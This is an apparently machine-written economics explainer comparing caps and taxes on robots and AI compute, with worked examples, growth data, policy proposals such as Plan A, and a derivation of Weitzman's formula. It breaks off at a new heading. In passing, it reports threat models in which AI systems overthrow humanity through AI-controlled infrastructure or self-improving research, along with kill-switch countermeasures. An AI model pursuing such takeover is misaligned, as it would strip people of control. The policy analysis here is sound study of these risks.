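# Caps or taxes for limiting robots and computing power during rapid automation

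## What are a cap and a tax on robots and compute, and why would anyone want either?

A government can use a cap or a tax to hold down how much of something people make or use. A cap is a legal limit on the number of units. A tax is a charge on each unit, and buyers decide how many they still want at the higher price. Governments have capped sulphur emissions, fishing catches and the number of cars in Singapore, and have taxed carbon, petrol and tobacco.

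Some economists and AI researchers have proposed capping or taxing robots and compute, the computing power of the chips that AI runs on. Taxes on AI have also reached mainstream policy research, for instance in Brookings' *Taxing artificial intelligence* (2026). Much of the concern is about speed. If AI systems learn to control machines as well as people control their own hands, robots could build the factories that build more robots. The number of robots might then double in about a year, according to a rough estimate in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

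### Three firms that want robots

The usual argument for a cap or a tax starts from external harm, which is damage that falls on people other than the buyer and the seller. A firm deciding whether to buy a robot compares what the machine will earn with what it costs. If the robot also hurts third parties, neither the buyer nor the seller has a reason to count that harm, so firms buy more robots than they would if they bore all the consequences. In 1920 the British economist Arthur Pigou argued for charging the buyer for the damage. In 1968 the Canadian economist John Dales proposed fixing the total amount of pollution and letting firms trade the rights to it.

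In an invented example, a car-parts factory, a warehouse and a hotel each have work for up to four robots. The table shows the marginal private value of each robot, which is what one more robot is worth to a firm after the firm has paid for the machine and its upkeep. The values fall from left to right because a firm puts its first robot on the job where it saves the most.

| Firm | First robot | Second robot | Third robot | Fourth robot |
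|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | $120,000 | $90,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| Warehouse | $100,000 | $70,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| Hotel | $65,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 | $5,000 |

With no limit, the firms buy all twelve robots, since even the hotel's fourth earns its owner something. Now suppose each robot does $50,000 of damage to outsiders (its marginal harm), and everybody knows this. The twelve robots are worth $665,000 to the firms and do $600,000 of harm, so society is only $65,000 better off with them. A complete ban would be slightly worse, because society would lose that $65,000.

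A tax of $50,000 per robot does much better. The factory buys three, the warehouse two and the hotel one. The hotel would break even on a second robot, and we assume it doesn't buy one. These six robots are worth $505,000 and do $300,000 of harm, which leaves society $205,000 better off. The government collects $300,000.

Alternatively, the government could cap the number of robots at six. Each robot then needs a permit, which is the right to make or use one unit under a cap, and the government auctions six permits. Suppose each firm bids what each robot is worth to it, and every winner pays the highest losing bid. The six best bids run from $120,000 down to $60,000. The highest losing bid is the hotel's $50,000 for its second robot, so each permit sells for $50,000. As under the tax, the factory ends up with three robots, the warehouse with two and the hotel with one, and the government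 collects $300,000.

The match is exact only because the hotel's second robot happens to be worth the same amount as the tax. Had it been worth $45,000, the permits would have sold for $45,000 and the auction would have raised $30,000 less than the tax, though the same firms would have owned the same robots. The three bidders might also bid low on purpose. With thousands of buyers, both problems would nearly disappear.

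The government could also give each firm two free permits and let the firms trade them, a system called cap-and-trade. The factory's third robot is worth $60,000 and the hotel's second is worth $50,000, so the factory buys a permit from the hotel at a price in between, and the robots end up where the auction would have put them. Without trading, the hotel would have kept its second robot and the factory would have gone without its third, losing $10,000 in value. The main difference from an auction is that the permits' value, about $300,000, goes to the firms instead of the treasury. A government with a tax could do the same by refunding each firm a flat $100,000. Under either policy, the number of robots and who gets the money are separate decisions.

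This example assumes the government knows the whole table. To set the tax, it needs to know only the harm per robot. To set the cap at six, it also needs to know how many robots firms will want at $50,000 each. If it has to guess how much firms value the robots, a tax and a cap no longer give the same result.

### How many robots and chips there are

The stock is all the units in existence, and the flow is the units added in a year. For industrial robots, mostly arms that weld, lift and assemble, the flow in 2025 was more than 600,000, up 11% on the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). The stock rose 9% to 5 million. China installed 354,000 robots, 59% of the world total, and the United States came second with almost 38,500. The federation, the industry's trade body, expects 655,000 installations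 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. Factory workers still far outnumber robots, with a world average of 152 industrial robots per 10,000 employees, or about one for every 66, according to the federation's *Press Releases* of autumn 2026. The same releases separately count almost 250,000 professional service robots shipped in 2025, a category that includes warehouse carriers.

Humanoid robots, the kind most likely to take over jobs designed around a human body, are a much smaller business that is growing much faster. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports that the market research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first three quarters. These counts are uncertain. For the first half of the year, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports more than 22,000 from Counterpoint,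 up close to 300% in a year, and 19,100 from another firm. A Chinese industry alliance claims over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. A government would have to decide what counts as a humanoid before it could cap their number or tax each sale.

Compute is easier to add up, because analysts can convert different chips into a common unit. The research group Epoch AI counts chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's rated number of 8-bit operations per second by the 1,979 trillion of one Nvidia H100, according to its *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Epoch AI estimates that the world had about 20.2 million H100-equivalents on 31 March 2026, and found that the stock had tripled during 2025. New capacity has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is slower than the roughly sixfold growth of 2023. There are hints of further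 slowing, but Epoch AI did not find them statistically significant and suggested that they may only reflect a lull before the next generation of Nvidia chips.

At 9% a year, the stock of industrial robots takes eight years to double. Compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year that Epoch AI measured, and at that pace it doubles in under nine months. So compute is already growing at the speed that worries people, while the case for limiting robots depends on a forecast that their growth will speed up.

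Forethought reached its estimate of about a year in two ways. The first starts from American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced about half as much value as its physical capital was worth. At that rate, factories that made only more factories and machines would double that capital in two years, and Forethought assumes that very capable AI managers could speed this up two to four times. The second starts from a $100,000 humanoid robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year, because it works day and night and faster than the average labourer. It would pay for itself in about five months. Forethought then lengthens the estimate to one or two years, because someone has to build the extra factories and rushed construction is expensive, and shortens it again because AI would replace human thinking. Forethought calls the estimate rough and has low confidence in its methods. Even if the estimate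 is wrong by a factor of three, robots would still be doubling more than twice as fast as they do now.

### Reasons for a limit

The most familiar worry is that machines will take jobs faster than people can adjust. When a robot replaces a worker, the worker loses a wage, but the firm's costs fall and in time its customers may pay less. Economists usually treat this as a shift of income from some people to others, which a government can deal with through ordinary taxes and benefits. The external harm comes from the change itself, through spending on unemployment benefits, wasted skills, damage to towns with one employer, and more competition for the remaining vacancies. This harm depends mostly on how many jobs disappear in a year. Replacing workers over ten years, as people retire and their children train for something else, may do little of it, while replacing the same number in eighteen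 months could do a great deal. The worry about jobs therefore supports slowing the addition of new machines much more than it supports permanently limiting their total number.

The worry about losing control of AI concerns the total stock of robots and compute. Forethought argues that building robots faster would bring forward the date at which AI systems could overthrow humanity, because many of the ways they could do so involve new physical infrastructure under AI control. Robots that can build power stations and chip factories also increase the supply of compute, and with it the number and ability of the AI systems. People who find this persuasive want a limit mainly to give researchers time to learn how to make the systems safe before there are too many of them to switch off. The argument is weaker as a case for a uniform charge, because a robot in a plant that makes more robots may add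 a lot to the danger, while a hotel's cleaning robot adds very little.

Military breakout means one country pulling so far ahead that the others can no longer defend themselves. Forethought argues that a nation leading in AI and robotics during a fast industrial expansion could quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage over the rest of the world. The people harmed would live abroad, so this danger is a weak reason for any single government to limit itself. The leader has the least motive to hold back, and a country that is behind does not reduce the danger by slowing down. But the danger is a reason for several governments to agree on a limit together.

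Strain on power grids is the most ordinary of the worries and the easiest to measure. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, about twice what New York City consumes. By July, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* was making the comparison with the whole of New York state. Data centres pay for the electricity they use, so the externality is the burden on others, such as new power lines that other customers help to fund or a higher risk of shortages for everyone nearby. A worldwide limit on chips is an indirect way to reduce that burden, since a grid operator can charge more for connections only where power is short.

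### The case for no limit

Every robot or chip that a limit prevents would have been worth something to somebody. In the three-firm example, the tax removes six robots that their owners valued at $160,000 in total. That is worthwhile if each robot would really have caused $50,000 of harm, and a loss if it would have caused none. Across an economy, the lost value could be very large, because these machines might make goods and labour cheap. Forethought, which takes the dangers seriously, also thinks that abundant physical labour could relieve hunger and disease and give everyone the material comfort that only the richest now have.

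The example leaves out medical and scientific progress, which strengthens this argument. Some kinds of research are short of laboratories, test rigs and other physical equipment, and Forethought expects that progress in those fields may not speed up until robots can build more of it. A limit on robots would then delay discoveries as well as goods. The firm that owns a laboratory robot also captures only part of what a new drug is worth to patients. The rest is an external benefit, so the right charge on a machine is its harm to outsiders minus its benefit to them. If the benefit is larger, the same reasoning supports a subsidy instead of a tax.

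A country that limited its own machines while China did not would give up output and might give up security too. China's plan for 2026 to 2030 puts robotics at the heart of its industrial system, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). China shipped 77.9% of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the market research firm IDC reported in TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026). The fear of military breakout is a reason to negotiate a limit for people who think the main powers could agree on one, and a reason to build as fast as possible for people who think they couldn't.

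### Errors in both directions

Nobody knows the harm of a robot or a chip to within a factor of ten, so any limit will be wrong to some degree. The cost of error is what society loses by having more or fewer machines than would be best.

Suppose the government limits the three firms in the earlier example to six robots because it believes each robot does $50,000 of harm. If the true figure is $110,000, only the factory's first robot is worth more than the harm it does. The other five are worth $385,000 to their owners and do $550,000 of damage, a net loss of $165,000. If the true figure is $15,000, the firms should have ten robots. The four missing robots would have been worth $145,000 and done $60,000 of damage, so having too few costs $85,000. A $50,000 tax would lead to the same six robots and the same losses, because the government is wrong only about the harm and still knows what the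 firms will pay for robots.

With real machines, a limit that is too strict is also easier to undo than one that is too loose. A government can relax a strict limit, and firms can build next year what they didn't build this year, although nothing can bring back people who died waiting for a treatment, and a rival may keep the lead it gained. A loose limit is harder to correct once the machines are at work, their owners depend on them and, in the worst case, the machines no longer obey anyone. Fast growth makes both errors larger. At the latest growth rate of compute, a mistaken one-year freeze would leave the world with less than two-fifths of the compute it would otherwise have had, and a freeze that came one year too late would lock in 2.6 times as much as intended.

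## What limits on robots and compute have been proposed?

The most detailed proposal for limiting robots and compute comes from *AI 2040*, a long scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published on 9 July 2026. The group recommends that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than people in every way, until 2040, a course it calls Plan A. In the scenario, the two governments make the deal in 2029, open AI research to the public and let companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. The group doesn't expect this to happen. It gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors.

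### Plan A's caps

Plan A introduces limits on robots and compute a few years after the deal. By the early 2030s, the economy is growing so fast that governments fear the growth will destabilise the world. They agree to restrict AI-run industry to special economic zones, monitored like data centres, and to cap the production of robots and compute with tradable permits. In 2032, the US cap is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, and a permit for one robot costs about $200,000. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that these limits are not one of Plan A's core principles.

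In the scenario, the production of robots and compute is allowed to grow fourfold a year, but Kokotajlo said in the interview that the permits hold growth to about one doubling a year. He was probably talking about the whole economy, since output in the scenario grows by about 85% a year in 2032 and 2033. An economy can grow more slowly than its robots and chips because it also needs other things, such as land and energy.

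A limit of fourfold growth a year would have stopped nobody in 2026, because compute grows about 2.5-fold a year and the stock of industrial robots grows 9%. A limit of one doubling a year would already slow compute. If the world's compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032, which is the scenario's cap for the United States alone. The cap would hold back only the much faster growth that the authors expect once AI and robots do most of the building.

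Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* warns that if the output of consumer hardware heads for about twice its current level, someone could gather enough ordinary chips to train AI in secret. It suggests cap-and-trade for consumer chips, a redesign that makes them useless for training, or both.

A loose cap still lets a huge stock of compute build up. Kokotajlo worries that if the deal collapsed, companies would resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as they had when they stopped. Plan A proposes destroying the compute added since the deal if that happens. Each side could hold kill switches for the other's new data centres, or build its own new data centres in third countries (the US in Mongolia, China in Canada), where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war. The cap in Plan A therefore mainly limits how fast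 compute grows, while the threat of destruction addresses the danger from the total stock.

### Would the permits pay for the dividend?

In the scenario, the government gives the permit revenue to citizens, and the dividend in 2032 is $45,000 a person. If, for example, the government auctioned 80 million robot permits at $200,000 each, it would collect $16 trillion, or roughly $45,700 a person in a country of about 350 million. Robot permits alone would then just cover the dividend. Compute permits would add $5 trillion for every $1,000 that buyers paid per H100-equivalent.

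The result holds if 80 million is the number of robots produced in one year, or if owners have to renew every permit each year. If 80 million is instead the total stock, and a permit lasts as long as its robot, only new robots bring in money. With the stock growing fourfold a year, 60 million of the 80 million robots would be new, and their permits would raise $12 trillion, or about $34,000 a person.

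Buyers would also have to be willing to pay, and $16 trillion is about half of what the US economy produced in 2025. Forethought's $100,000 robot does $240,000 worth of work a year. A $200,000 annual permit would leave $40,000 a year for the robot, its power and its repairs. If the permit instead lasted for the robot's life, the robot would earn back the cost of both in about 15 months, before upkeep, and firms would probably bid well above $200,000. But 80 million robots working day and night would reduce what each could earn per hour, which would lower the price of a permit.

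The dividends planned for later years are much larger. In *Buying Into the Singularity*, a podcast interview with Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the proposal, the dividend is $1 million a year and rises to $10 million by 2040. Paying $1 million to everyone in the US would cost $350 trillion a year, about three times the world's current annual output. If the robot cap grew fourfold a year after 2032, the US would have permits for 5.1 billion robots in 2035, and each permit would have to bring in about $68,000 a year to cover that. If the cap only doubled each year, there would be 640 million permits, and each would have to bring in about $550,000.

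Séb Krier, who works at an AI lab, doubts that any of this will happen on schedule and doesn't expect output to grow by even 50% in 2032. He thinks AI Futures Project moves far too quickly from AI that can do a task to robots that are reliable, legal to use and able to replace almost all labour. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, AI Futures Project answers that it has explained its growth forecast at length and that Krier doesn't engage with the explanation. If Krier is right and firms want fewer robots than the cap allows, permits would sell for almost nothing and there would be no dividend to pay.

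### Why permits and not a tax?

Kokotajlo gives revenue as one benefit of the permits. One of his co-authors, replying to comments on *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, calls cap-and-trade "the maximally libertarian way" to regulate, because it leaves more to the market than central planning would. These are good reasons to prefer auctioned permits to a ban or to quotas that officials assign to each firm, but they don't favor a cap over a tax, which also raises money and lets firms decide who gets the machines.

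The deal with China is a better reason to choose a cap over a tax. Each government wants to know how many machines the other will have, and a cap sets a number that inspectors can check. Under a tax, each would have to trust the other to collect the money and then guess how many machines firms would still buy. A government could also secretly refund the tax to its own firms.

The US and China would still have to agree on the size of their caps. If they set the caps in proportion to the industrial robots each installed in 2025, China would be allowed about nine robots for every one in the US. If they went by population, it would be allowed about four.

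Krier objects that the plan creates "state-administered scarcity rents", meaning income that permits earn their owners only because the government has limited the supply. He also compares using a ceiling to spread AI more widely to using rent control to increase the supply of housing. The objection about rents also applies to a tax, because a $200,000 tax would take the same money from the same buyers. But a government that relied on permit revenue would have a motive to set the wrong cap. In the three-firm example, suppose each robot did $110,000 of harm. The best cap would be one robot, and its permit would sell for $100,000. Six permits would raise $300,000, so a treasury that wanted money would prefer six, and citizens who depended on a dividend for their income might too.

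### Permits for training and for answering queries

Some proposals would limit the use of compute instead of the number of machines. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph's article for the World Economic Forum, proposes permits only for high-stakes training runs, the computations that produce the most powerful models. A regulator would decide which runs count, using the amount of compute and other signs of how capable the model will be. It would then cap the total compute for those runs in each period and let developers trade permits.

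The permits are also risk-weighted. Independent evaluators rate each developer's safeguards, and the rating raises or lowers the number of permits it needs. Suppose two developers each want to use 100 units of compute. One has strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.8, so it needs 80 permits. The other has a multiplier of 1.5 and needs 150. The second developer can save money by improving its safeguards, which is Christoph's aim. But the total amount of compute is no longer fixed. A supply of 1,000 permits would allow 1,250 units if every developer had a multiplier of 0.8, but only 667 if every multiplier were 1.5. Generous ratings would therefore loosen the cap without a vote.

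Christoph argues for permits on compute because compute is easy to measure. Cloud companies already log and bill it by the hour, whereas judging what a model can do is partly subjective. The same records could be used to collect a tax, but Christoph doesn't compare permits with a tax. He concludes that imperfect pricing is better than no pricing, which applies to a tax at least as well. He admits that developers might split up their training runs to stay below the threshold, and he proposes random audits with rising penalties.

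In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose limiting only inference, which means running a finished model to answer queries. They want to cut emissions and help academics and small companies compete with firms that can buy more chips. They aren't trying to slow AI. They argue that efficiency can drive its growth, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, which developed more efficient models after US export rules restricted its access to the best chips.

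The government would give each company free allowances for the energy it uses. The number of allowances would be the company's amount of computation, multiplied by a benchmark for the energy each operation should need and by a factor that officials can adjust, for instance to reward clean power. Companies could sell spare allowances or store them. Suppose the benchmark is 9 units of energy per operation, the factor is 1, and two companies perform 100 operations each. Both receive 900 allowances. The first uses 10 units per operation, so it needs 1,000 allowances and has to buy 100. The second uses 8 units per operation, so it needs 800 and can sell its spare 100 to the first.

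If both companies doubled their computation, their allowances would double too, and the trade would still balance at twice the energy. The rule therefore limits energy per operation without fixing a total, which makes it an efficiency standard more than a cap in the sense used here. Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies in their model would do less computing than they would without the scheme, which is a weaker guarantee than a limit on the amount of computing.

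Of these authors, Bornstein and Bedi come closest to arguing against a tax. They say a broad tax on data centres' electricity would be unfair to centres that run on clean power and would drive companies to other countries. Taxing emissions instead of electricity would avoid the unfairness. Whether companies would leave depends on who keeps the money. Free allowances make moving abroad less attractive because companies keep the value of the allowances, and refunding a tax in proportion to output would have much the same effect.

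### A limit on research instead of use

Kokotajlo also suggests a rule that the US could adopt before any deal with China. AI companies would have to use, for example, 80% of their compute to serve customers, leaving 20% for research and development. A company with 100,000 chips could use 20,000 for research. To use 40,000, it would need 200,000 chips and enough customers to keep the other 160,000 busy.

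The 80/20 rule caps the share of computing power used for research, but the total can grow without limit. Kokotajlo's main fear is that AI will take over AI research and improve itself faster than people can keep it safe, and capping the research share would slow that down. A cap on deployment, such as Plan A's robot permits, slows job losses by limiting how many machines do ordinary work. The 80/20 rule might instead speed up job losses, because companies would have to find paying work for chips they would rather use for research. Kokotajlo accepts this, and told 80,000 Hours that the world would be much better off if AI companies automated other people's jobs first and their own last.

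Limits that fall only on inference would therefore conflict with the 80/20 rule. If permits raised the cost of answering queries but not of research, a company would have a reason to move chips from customers to research. Limits on training would encourage the opposite. Plan A's compute permits cover chips whatever their use, so they don't favour either.

A tax on research compute could have the same effect as the 80/20 rule if it were set at the right rate, but that rate would be hard to find. The companies with the most to gain from getting ahead might pay almost any tax, and nobody outside them knows how much they would pay.

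### Taxes to raise money

A tax would have to be about $200,000 per robot, the same as the permit price, to hold the US to 80 million robots. Proposed rates are far lower because most proponents want a tax mainly to replace lost revenue.

A robot tax charges a firm for using a machine to do a person's work. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates popularized the idea in a 2017 interview. He argued that if a robot replaces a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work, the government should tax it at about the same level as the worker. In the US, federal income tax and both halves of the payroll tax on a $50,000 wage come to about $11,000 a year. Economists who have calculated a rate tend to get a lower one. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning estimated in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2022) that the best tax for reducing inequality is between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value. On a $100,000 robot, that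 is at most $3,700, less than a fiftieth of Plan A's permit price.

Low rates like these would hardly slow automation. In the three-firm example, a tax of $11,000 per robot would remove only the two least valuable of the twelve robots and raise $110,000 from the other ten. This would suit a government that mainly wants revenue, because a tax raises nothing from machines that people decide not to buy.

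A token tax falls on what AI produces. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and companies sell access by the token. Bornstein and Bedi report that the economists Korinek and Lockwood proposed such a tax in 2025, along with general taxes on consumption, partly to raise revenue and partly to discourage wasteful use. In the same year Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested that the government might take about 3% of what AI companies earn from the use of their models and redistribute it. A customer who spent $100,000 on AI would pay at most $3,000 more. A token tax would not cover the computing that a company does for its own research, because the company doesn't sell those tokens. At a high rate, the tax would also move chips from customers to research, as a cap on inference would.

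A compute tax could apply to chips, the number of operations they perform or the electricity they use. In 2024, Hebous and Vernon-Lin proposed taxing data centres' electricity at $0.052 per kilowatt-hour to cut carbon emissions and air pollution. In January 2026 the world's 15 million H100-equivalents needed about 10 gigawatts, or two-thirds of a kilowatt each, so the tax on running one all year would be about $300. That is about 1% of the price of an H100, which is about $30,000. The tax might persuade a company to buy more efficient chips, but it would not persuade many to buy fewer. Some economists object to any tax on compute because nearly every industry will need compute.

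Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked for taxes on AI as well. *Sam Altman Says AI Will Soon Cause Widespread Job Loss* (Small, 2026) describes his company's blueprint, which would shift taxes from payrolls to capital gains because machines would do most of the work. AI companies would also help pay for a national fund that gives every American a stake in the growth. Altman wants to share the gains from automation, and slowing it down would reduce them.

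### Taxes to slow automation

Other people want a tax to deter firms from replacing workers. Ahn (2024), in *Navigating the future of work*, proposes taxing companies that use AI and robots capable of making their own decisions. The revenue would support workers who lose their jobs, and the tax would discourage firms from automating where they gain little from it. Ahn thinks the law might have to treat robots as legal persons, though without human rights, to give the tax a clear basis. Legal personhood seems unnecessary, since governments tax cars by registering them. But a register of robots would need a definition of a robot, and software that replaces a clerk has no physical machine to register.

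In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), the economists Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas make the strongest argument for slowing automation. They describe it as an arms race between companies. A company that holds back on its own keeps paying wages while its rivals cut their costs, so it automates too, even if it knows they will all end up worse off. Their remedy is a tax on automation of the kind Pigou proposed. Their argument would justify a cap just as well, since a tax or a cap would hold back every company at once, but a cap takes more information to set, as in the three-firm example.

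Santens (2026), in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All...*, builds on their argument but wants the tax to do more than slow automation. Companies could avoid it by sharing their gains through a four-day week at full pay, lower prices for customers, or a dividend to the people they replaced. Each option costs the company money, so automation would still be less profitable than it is now, but the options don't slow it equally. A shorter week gives the company a reason to keep more people. Lower prices bring in more customers, and the company may buy more robots to serve them. If the purpose is to limit the number of machines, a company that cuts its prices should still pay the tax.

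Governments could also require a refundable deposit. In Bornstein and Bedi's version, an AI company pays a deposit before it trains a model, gets it back with interest if the model causes no safety problems within a set time, and otherwise loses all of it. A careful company would therefore lose only the use of its money for a while. This charges for bad outcomes more directly than a tax on every chip, but it fails if the harm is larger than the deposit or comes after the government has returned the money.

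## Why do a cap and a tax stop being equivalent when costs are uncertain?

In the three-firm example, a cap of six robots and a tax of $50,000 left each firm with the same number of robots, because the government knew what every robot was worth. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman asked what happens when a government must set its rule before it knows what the rule will cost. He found that a cap and a tax then lead to different errors, and derived a short formula for which one does less damage.

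Weitzman wrote about producing something useful, such as clean air, at a cost officials can only estimate. A limit on robots fits the same model. Its cost is the value firms lose by going without robots they want, so a government that doesn't know how much firms will want robots doesn't know what its limit will cost.

### Two lines and a surprise

Let K be the number of robots. The marginal private value of a robot is

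a + θ − vK

Here a is the value of the first robot, and v is the slope, or how fast the value of each additional robot falls. θ (theta) is a surprise that firms know about when they buy but the government doesn't know about when it sets the rule. It averages zero, and its variance, σ², measures how large the surprises tend to be. A positive θ might mean that robots became cheaper to build, or that better software let them do more jobs. Surprises that affect a single firm largely cancel out across thousands of buyers, so θ represents surprises that affect all of them at once.

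The marginal harm is

h0 + hK

The first robot does h0 of harm, and h is how fast the harm rises as robots multiply.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Robots are counted in millions and money in thousands of dollars. With a = 100 and v = 1, the first robot is worth $100,000, and each additional million robots lowers the value of the next one by $1,000. With h0 = 20 and h = 0.6, the first robot does $20,000 of harm, and each additional million raises the harm of the next one by $600. The surprise θ is equally likely to be +16 or −16, so every robot turns out to be worth either $16,000 more or $16,000 less than the government expected.

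Without a surprise, the two lines meet at 50 million robots, where the next robot is worth $50,000 and does $50,000 of harm. The government gets the same result by capping the number at 50 million or charging $50,000 a robot. With no limit, firms would buy 100 million robots, which would be worth $5 trillion to them and do $5 trillion of harm. Either policy leaves society $2 trillion better off than that.

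### Too few robots or too many

Suppose robots turn out to be worth $16,000 more than expected. The best number of robots is then 60 million, because the 60-millionth robot is worth $56,000 and does $56,000 of harm.

Under the cap there are still 50 million robots, and firms bid the permit price up to $66,000. The next robot would have been worth $66,000 and done $50,000 of harm, so society loses $16,000 by not having it. The loss per robot shrinks to zero by the 60-millionth, so it averages $8,000 across the 10 million missing robots, for a total of $80 billion.

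Under the tax, firms keep buying robots until the next one is worth only $50,000, which happens at 66 million robots, 6 million too many. The last of these extra robots does $9,600 more harm than it is worth, and the average one does $4,800 more, so the total loss is $28.8 billion.

If robots turn out to be worth $16,000 less than expected, the best number is 40 million. The cap now allows too many, 50 million, and permits sell for $34,000. Firms have only 34 million under the tax, which is too few. The losses are the same as before, so on average the government loses $80 billion with the cap and $28.8 billion with the tax.

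When costs are uncertain, a cap sets the quantity but leaves the price uncertain, while a tax sets the price but leaves the quantity uncertain. The blogger felipecalerof applies this to limits on AI compute in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* A cap gives more certainty about how much compute companies use, but it could devastate the industry if set too low, and a tax gives more certainty about the policy's effect on the industry.

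Suppose harm rises five times as fast (h = 3) and everything else stays the same. Each additional million robots now raises the harm of the next robot by $3,000. The lines meet at 20 million robots, and the matching tax is $80,000. With the surprise, the best number is either 24 million or 16 million. The cap misses it by 4 million either way, while the tax leads to 36 million or 4 million robots and misses by 12 million.

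| Harm added by each million robots | Surprise in a robot's value | Best number | Number under the cap | Number under the tax | Loss under the cap | Loss under the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600 | +$16,000 | 60 million | 50 million | 66 million | $80 billion | $28.8 billion |
| $600 | −$16,000 | 40 million | 50 million | 34 million | $80 billion | $28.8 billion |
| $3,000 | +$16,000 | 24 million | 20 million | 36 million | $32 billion | $288 billion |
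| $3,000 | −$16,000 | 16 million | 20 million | 4 million | $32 billion | $288 billion |

When robots become more valuable, society should have more of them, but fewer than firms want, because the extra robots also cause more harm. A cap keeps the number fixed, while a tax lets firms choose how many to add. In the first case, the best number rises by 10 million and the number under the tax rises by 16 million, so the tax comes closer than the cap. In the second case, the best number rises by only 4 million while the number under the tax still rises by 16 million, so the cap is better.

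Choosing the wrong policy also matters more when harm rises steeply. When harm rises slowly, choosing the cap instead of the tax costs $51.2 billion, which is small beside the roughly $2 trillion that either policy is worth. When harm rises steeply, an ideal policy would make society about $832 billion better off than having no robots, and the tax loses more than a third of that gain.

### Deriving the formula

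The same steps work for any straight lines. The government sets the cap where the two lines meet on average, which is at

(a − h0)/(v + h)

Once firms learn θ, the best number of robots shifts by θ/(v + h) to (a + θ − h0)/(v + h). The cap stays fixed, so its error equals that shift, which in the first example is 16/1.6, or 10 million robots.

Under the tax, firms buy until the next robot is worth exactly what they have to pay. The number therefore moves by θ/v, or 16 million in the example. The tax's error is the difference between that and the best move:

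θ/v − θ/(v + h) = θh/(v(v + h))

That is 6 million in the example.

To turn errors into money, notice that the gap between a robot's value and its harm widens by v + h for each unit away from the best number. The loss is the area of a triangle, which is half of (v + h) times the square of the error. For the cap that gives

θ²/(2(v + h))

and for the tax

θ²h²/(2v²(v + h))

Subtract the second from the first, and the factor (v + h) cancels, because v² − h² is (v − h)(v + h). Then average over all possible surprises, which replaces θ² with the variance σ². The result is

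advantage of the tax over the cap = σ²(v − h)/(2v²)

In the example, σ² is 256, and the formula gives the same results as the table. When h is 0.6, the result is 256 × 0.4/2, or $51.2 billion in favour of the tax. When h is 3, it is 256 × (−2)/2, or $256 billion in favour of the cap.

Which policy is better depends only on whether v or h is larger. If the value of each additional robot falls faster than its harm rises, the tax is better. If the harm rises faster, the cap is better, and if the two slopes are equal, the two policies are equally good. In the three-firm example, each robot did the same $50,000 of harm, so h was zero, and a tax would have led to the right number of robots whatever the surprise.

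The size of the surprise affects how much the choice matters but not which policy is better. The advantage grows with the square of the surprise, so doubling the surprise to $32,000 would raise the tax's advantage in the first example from $51.2 billion to $204.8 billion. Surprises that large are plausible for robots, since permits might sell for Plan A's $200,000 or, if Krier is right, for almost nothing.

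Adar and Griffin (1976), in *Uncertainty and the Choice of Pollution Control Instruments*, derived the same expression for a pollution tax and an auction of pollution permits, so the formula also covers cap-and-trade.

If officials gave every firm its own quota and banned trading, the tax would have a further advantage. Weitzman showed that this advantage grows with the number of firms whose costs vary independently, because a tax shifts production toward the firms that can do it most cheaply and separate quotas don't. He noted that a market in permits removes this advantage and leaves the original question of whether to fix the total or the price.

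### When a tax can go badly wrong

With v = 1 and surprises of $16,000, the tax beats the cap by at most $128 billion, when harm doesn't rise. As harm gets steeper, that advantage shrinks and then becomes a loss, which has no upper limit. Weitzman concluded that prices can be a disastrous choice far more often than quantities can, and suspected that planners who were unsure of the slopes would often prefer quantities because they avoid the worst mistakes.

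A tax is also dangerous when v is small, because robots then keep most of their value as they multiply and a small mistake in the tax changes their number enormously. Suppose each additional million robots lowers the value of the next by only $250 and, as in the first example, raises its harm by $600. The cap would be about 94 million robots and the tax about $76,500. Under the tax, a surprise of $16,000 would lead to either 158 million or 30 million robots, depending on its direction. The average loss would be $867 billion under the tax and $151 billion under the cap.

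Robots that can do only a few jobs probably lose value quickly as firms add more, because firms run out of good places to put them. Robots that can do most of what people do might lose value slowly, because firms can keep moving them into other kinds of work. The case for a tax may therefore weaken as robots become more general, even if each robot is no more harmful than before.

The government may not know the slope v either, and Weitzman showed in a footnote that this uncertainty favors the cap. In the first example, a $1,000 rise in the tax removes a million robots. Suppose instead that it is equally likely to remove 200,000 or 1.8 million, regardless of whether robots turn out to be more or less valuable. The average response is still a million, but the tax's advantage falls from $51.2 billion to about $2 billion, because the harm when firms react very strongly exceeds the benefit when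 they hardly react. Nobody has yet sold a general-purpose robot under a heavy tax, so the first government to impose such a tax would have little evidence about how firms respond.

### Uncertainty about the harm

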